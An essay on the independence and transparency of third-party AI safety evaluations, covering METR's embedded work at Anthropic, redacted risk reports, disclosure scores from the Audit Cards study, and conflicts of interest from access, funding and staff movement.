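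Anthropic has chosen to separate METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. When a question requires knowing the architecture, Anthropic says it will generally try to share it after internal approval.

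Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, gave a further reason for the November redactions. He argued that if Anthropic revealed exactly what was speeding up its research, other developers could use this as a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This is a serious argument, since a method that doubled the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor. But it also means that the better the evidence that AI is speeding up research, the stronger the reason to hide it, so the public would have the least information when the findings were most alarming. The company that decides what to hide would also benefit commercially from hiding it.

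Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold from the public. The published version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. This would make it harder for a company to withhold embarrassing facts by claiming they are dangerous. Such a reviewer would be hard to find, though, because few people outside the leading companies know enough about training methods to judge what would help a competitor.

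### Why a verdict is not enough

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She contends that companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend their time producing evidence. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

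Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

McCandlish's argument is in tension with the first of these benefits, because published details can spread ways to speed up research as well as ways to make it safer. Separating the two would help, but that may be hard to do cleanly with evidence about the pace of research. METR came closer to Cotra's ideal in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, publishing an appendix on its methods but withholding its prompts and code.

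A reviewer who has read a company's private documents can notice when the public version leaves out some of the company's doubts, even without seeing the underlying evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August Risk Report, put its central estimate of the speed-up from AI just under a factor of two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version gave the speed-up as less than two. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

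### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers also need to know who did an evaluation and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report include six kinds of information. They based the list on 25 earlier papers and refined it through expert interviews.

They then examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. On each item, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

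| Item | What evaluators should disclose | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, background and possible biases | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested and why; what would make the findings out of date; whether they will repeat the test | 1.25 |
| Method | The test procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model and its safeguards; time, computing and funding | 0.35 |
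| Process integrity | How the auditors were chosen, who paid them and what incentives they had | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, a way to request corrections, a summary and clear definitions | 1.10 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports gave even minimal information about access, and only 3 about process integrity. All three were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, the evaluators whose independence mattered most to readers, scored zero for process integrity because they disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

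These scores don't show that the evaluators had conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues graded disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Practice has also changed since then. METR's Sol post lists the access METR had and OpenAI's right of approval, but not how OpenAI chose METR or whether METR received any payment.

### Access, payment and jobs

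Most evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped what they wrote and redacted.

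An evaluator can publicly criticize a company and still keep its access. In May 2026, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and Anthropic gave it far more access later that year. This is encouraging, but it's only one company's response, and few other evaluators could replace METR.

Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying for work by Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If Faculty found a problem that required Anthropic to restrict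 Claude Code, Accenture's work could suffer.

Anthropic acknowledged that evaluators' funding should come from pooled or government sources, but said neither existed yet. Several developers could pay into a pooled fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluators. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose its next contract because of a critical report.

Developers have also given evaluators free use of models. METR said in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that companies had provided compute credits for its research. Credits probably influence an evaluator less than pre-release access does, because an evaluator can raise money to use a public model but can't buy access to an unreleased one.

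Staff who move between evaluators and developers create another conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period for jobs at competitors. To protect evaluators' independence, it would also have to cover jobs at the assessed company. Otherwise, someone could write a lenient report on a company and apply for a job there soon afterwards.

### What a regulator can check

A developer might show a regulator material that it would never publish. The regulator can then examine the evidence, ask for more and compare companies. The European AI Office can do this with the Model Reports it receives. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator understood the evidence or acted on it.

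When evaluators publish the evidence, anyone can question their reasoning, as Toby Ord did with METR's published scores. Public evidence is most useful for questions like the pace of research, where experts disagree about how to interpret the data. Confidential reporting is better for the details of a biological threat or a way past a company's safeguards, where publication could cause harm.

A government can also keep the rules of its tests secret. The White House decided to show its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release, arguing that the government has a responsibility to share how it reviews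 models. Without the framework, outside scientists can't judge what it means for a model to have been through the review.

Public and confidential reporting can work together. An evaluator could give a regulator the complete report and publish a redacted one, and the regulator could confirm that every redaction was justified. In Illinois's audits, however, the state also gets only a redacted copy, so it may be unable to tell whether a company has removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.
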